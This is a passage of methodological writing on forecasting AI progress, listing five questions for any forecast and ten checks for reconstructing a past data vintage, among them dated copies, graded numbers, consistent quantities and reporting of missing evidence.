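Costa proposes five questions for any forecast of AI progress. They ask whether the target is explicit, whether enough systems have both the predictor and the outcome, whether the forecaster has linked different versions of a benchmark, whether the record includes the test conditions, and whether the uncertainty allows for shared sources. Someone else's reconstruction of a past vintage needs further checks:

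1. **Dated copies.** A reader should be able to open the version of each document that was public at the cutoff. A link to a live page is not enough. The web page for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* warns that its chart has changed since publication as the data grew.
2. **Grades for every number.** The author should separate published, derivable and backfilled values, and should grade the starting value as carefully as the growth rate. A forecast with a derivable rate and a backfilled start is not a forecast from the vintage.
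3. **Selection of systems.** The rule for including a system should use only facts known at the cutoff. Later citation counts, later fame and filters that compare a system with its successors all fail this test.
4. **Choice of period.** If the trend starts at a turning point, the author should show that people could see the turning point at the time.
5. **One quantity throughout.** The start, the growth rate and the target should all describe the same thing. Common mismatches are an average start with a record-setting target, a price trend applied to training compute, and game-playing systems counted with and without the games they played against themselves.
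6. **One change at a time.** If the author changes the rule, the start and the data together, the gap doesn't measure the effect of the vintage.
7. **A stated outcome.** The author should name the dataset and date used to score the forecast, and should rerun the score with at least one other vintage.
8. **Ranges in the final answer.** Intervals for the doubling time and errors in the starting value should appear as ranges of dates. A factor-of-two error in the start shifts the forecast by one full doubling time.
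9. **Other reasonable choices.** The author should report a second starting system and a second target. If the conclusion changes, it depends on those choices more than on the vintage.
10. **Missing evidence.** The reconstruction should list the searches that found nothing and the known systems without usable figures, so that a later researcher who finds a missing document can tell which forecasts to rerun.
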